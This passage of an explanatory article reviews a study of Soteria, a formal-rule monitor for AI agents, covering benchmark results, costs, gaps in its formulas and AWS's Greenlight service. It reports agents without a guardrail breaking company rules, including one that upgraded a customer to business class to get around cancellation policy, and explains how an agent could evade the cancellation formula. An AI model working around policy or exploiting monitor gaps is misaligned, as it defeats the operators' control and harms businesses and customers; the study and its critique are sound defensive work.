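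| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs. As with the network-data generators, this follows largely from the test's design, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation. The gains in success are more informative, but less certain than they appear in the table. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries. On average, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run.

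The monitor accounts for much of the improvement. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 32% of the time with a plan, whether or not the plan was verified, and 38% once it could use sub-plans. Adding the monitor raised this to 62% and cut the violations from 22 to zero. He and colleagues added the monitor last, so they did not measure how well it works without a plan.

They conclude that an agent can be made safe without becoming less useful, but their Toolathlon results only partly support this. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of those tasks, though it broke rules in more than half of them. With Soteria, it completed 19%, and the cost per task fell from 97 cents to 43. On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost more than every alternative because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

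### Rules that the formulas miss

Writing the specifications took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in total. People reviewed the formulas before use, but when He and colleagues audited the results, they still found wrong and missing formulas and corrected them.

The published formulas leave at least two gaps. One of the paper's example plans lets insured passengers cancel only for reasons of health or weather, but the formula for cancellations requires only that the passenger is insured, so it would accept an insured passenger who had changed their mind. The second gap involves an agent without a guardrail that upgraded a customer to business class because business-class bookings can be cancelled. The paper describes this as a workaround that the policy does not permit, and explains that Soteria would have stopped the agent because it had not checked for flown flights. However,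 an agent that made this check and looked up the upgraded booking again could use the same workaround and still satisfy the cancellation formula.

AWS now offers a commercial service of this kind. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, runs outside the agent's control, checks each tool call against approved policies and blocks violations. A language model drafts the policies from company documents, and people approve them. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman claims that the mathematics leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That can be true only of the formal rules, since the model and the reviewers can both misinterpret the documents. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*,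 Shawn Bice of AWS makes the narrower claim that a proof covers only the policies and the system the customer has specified and modelled.
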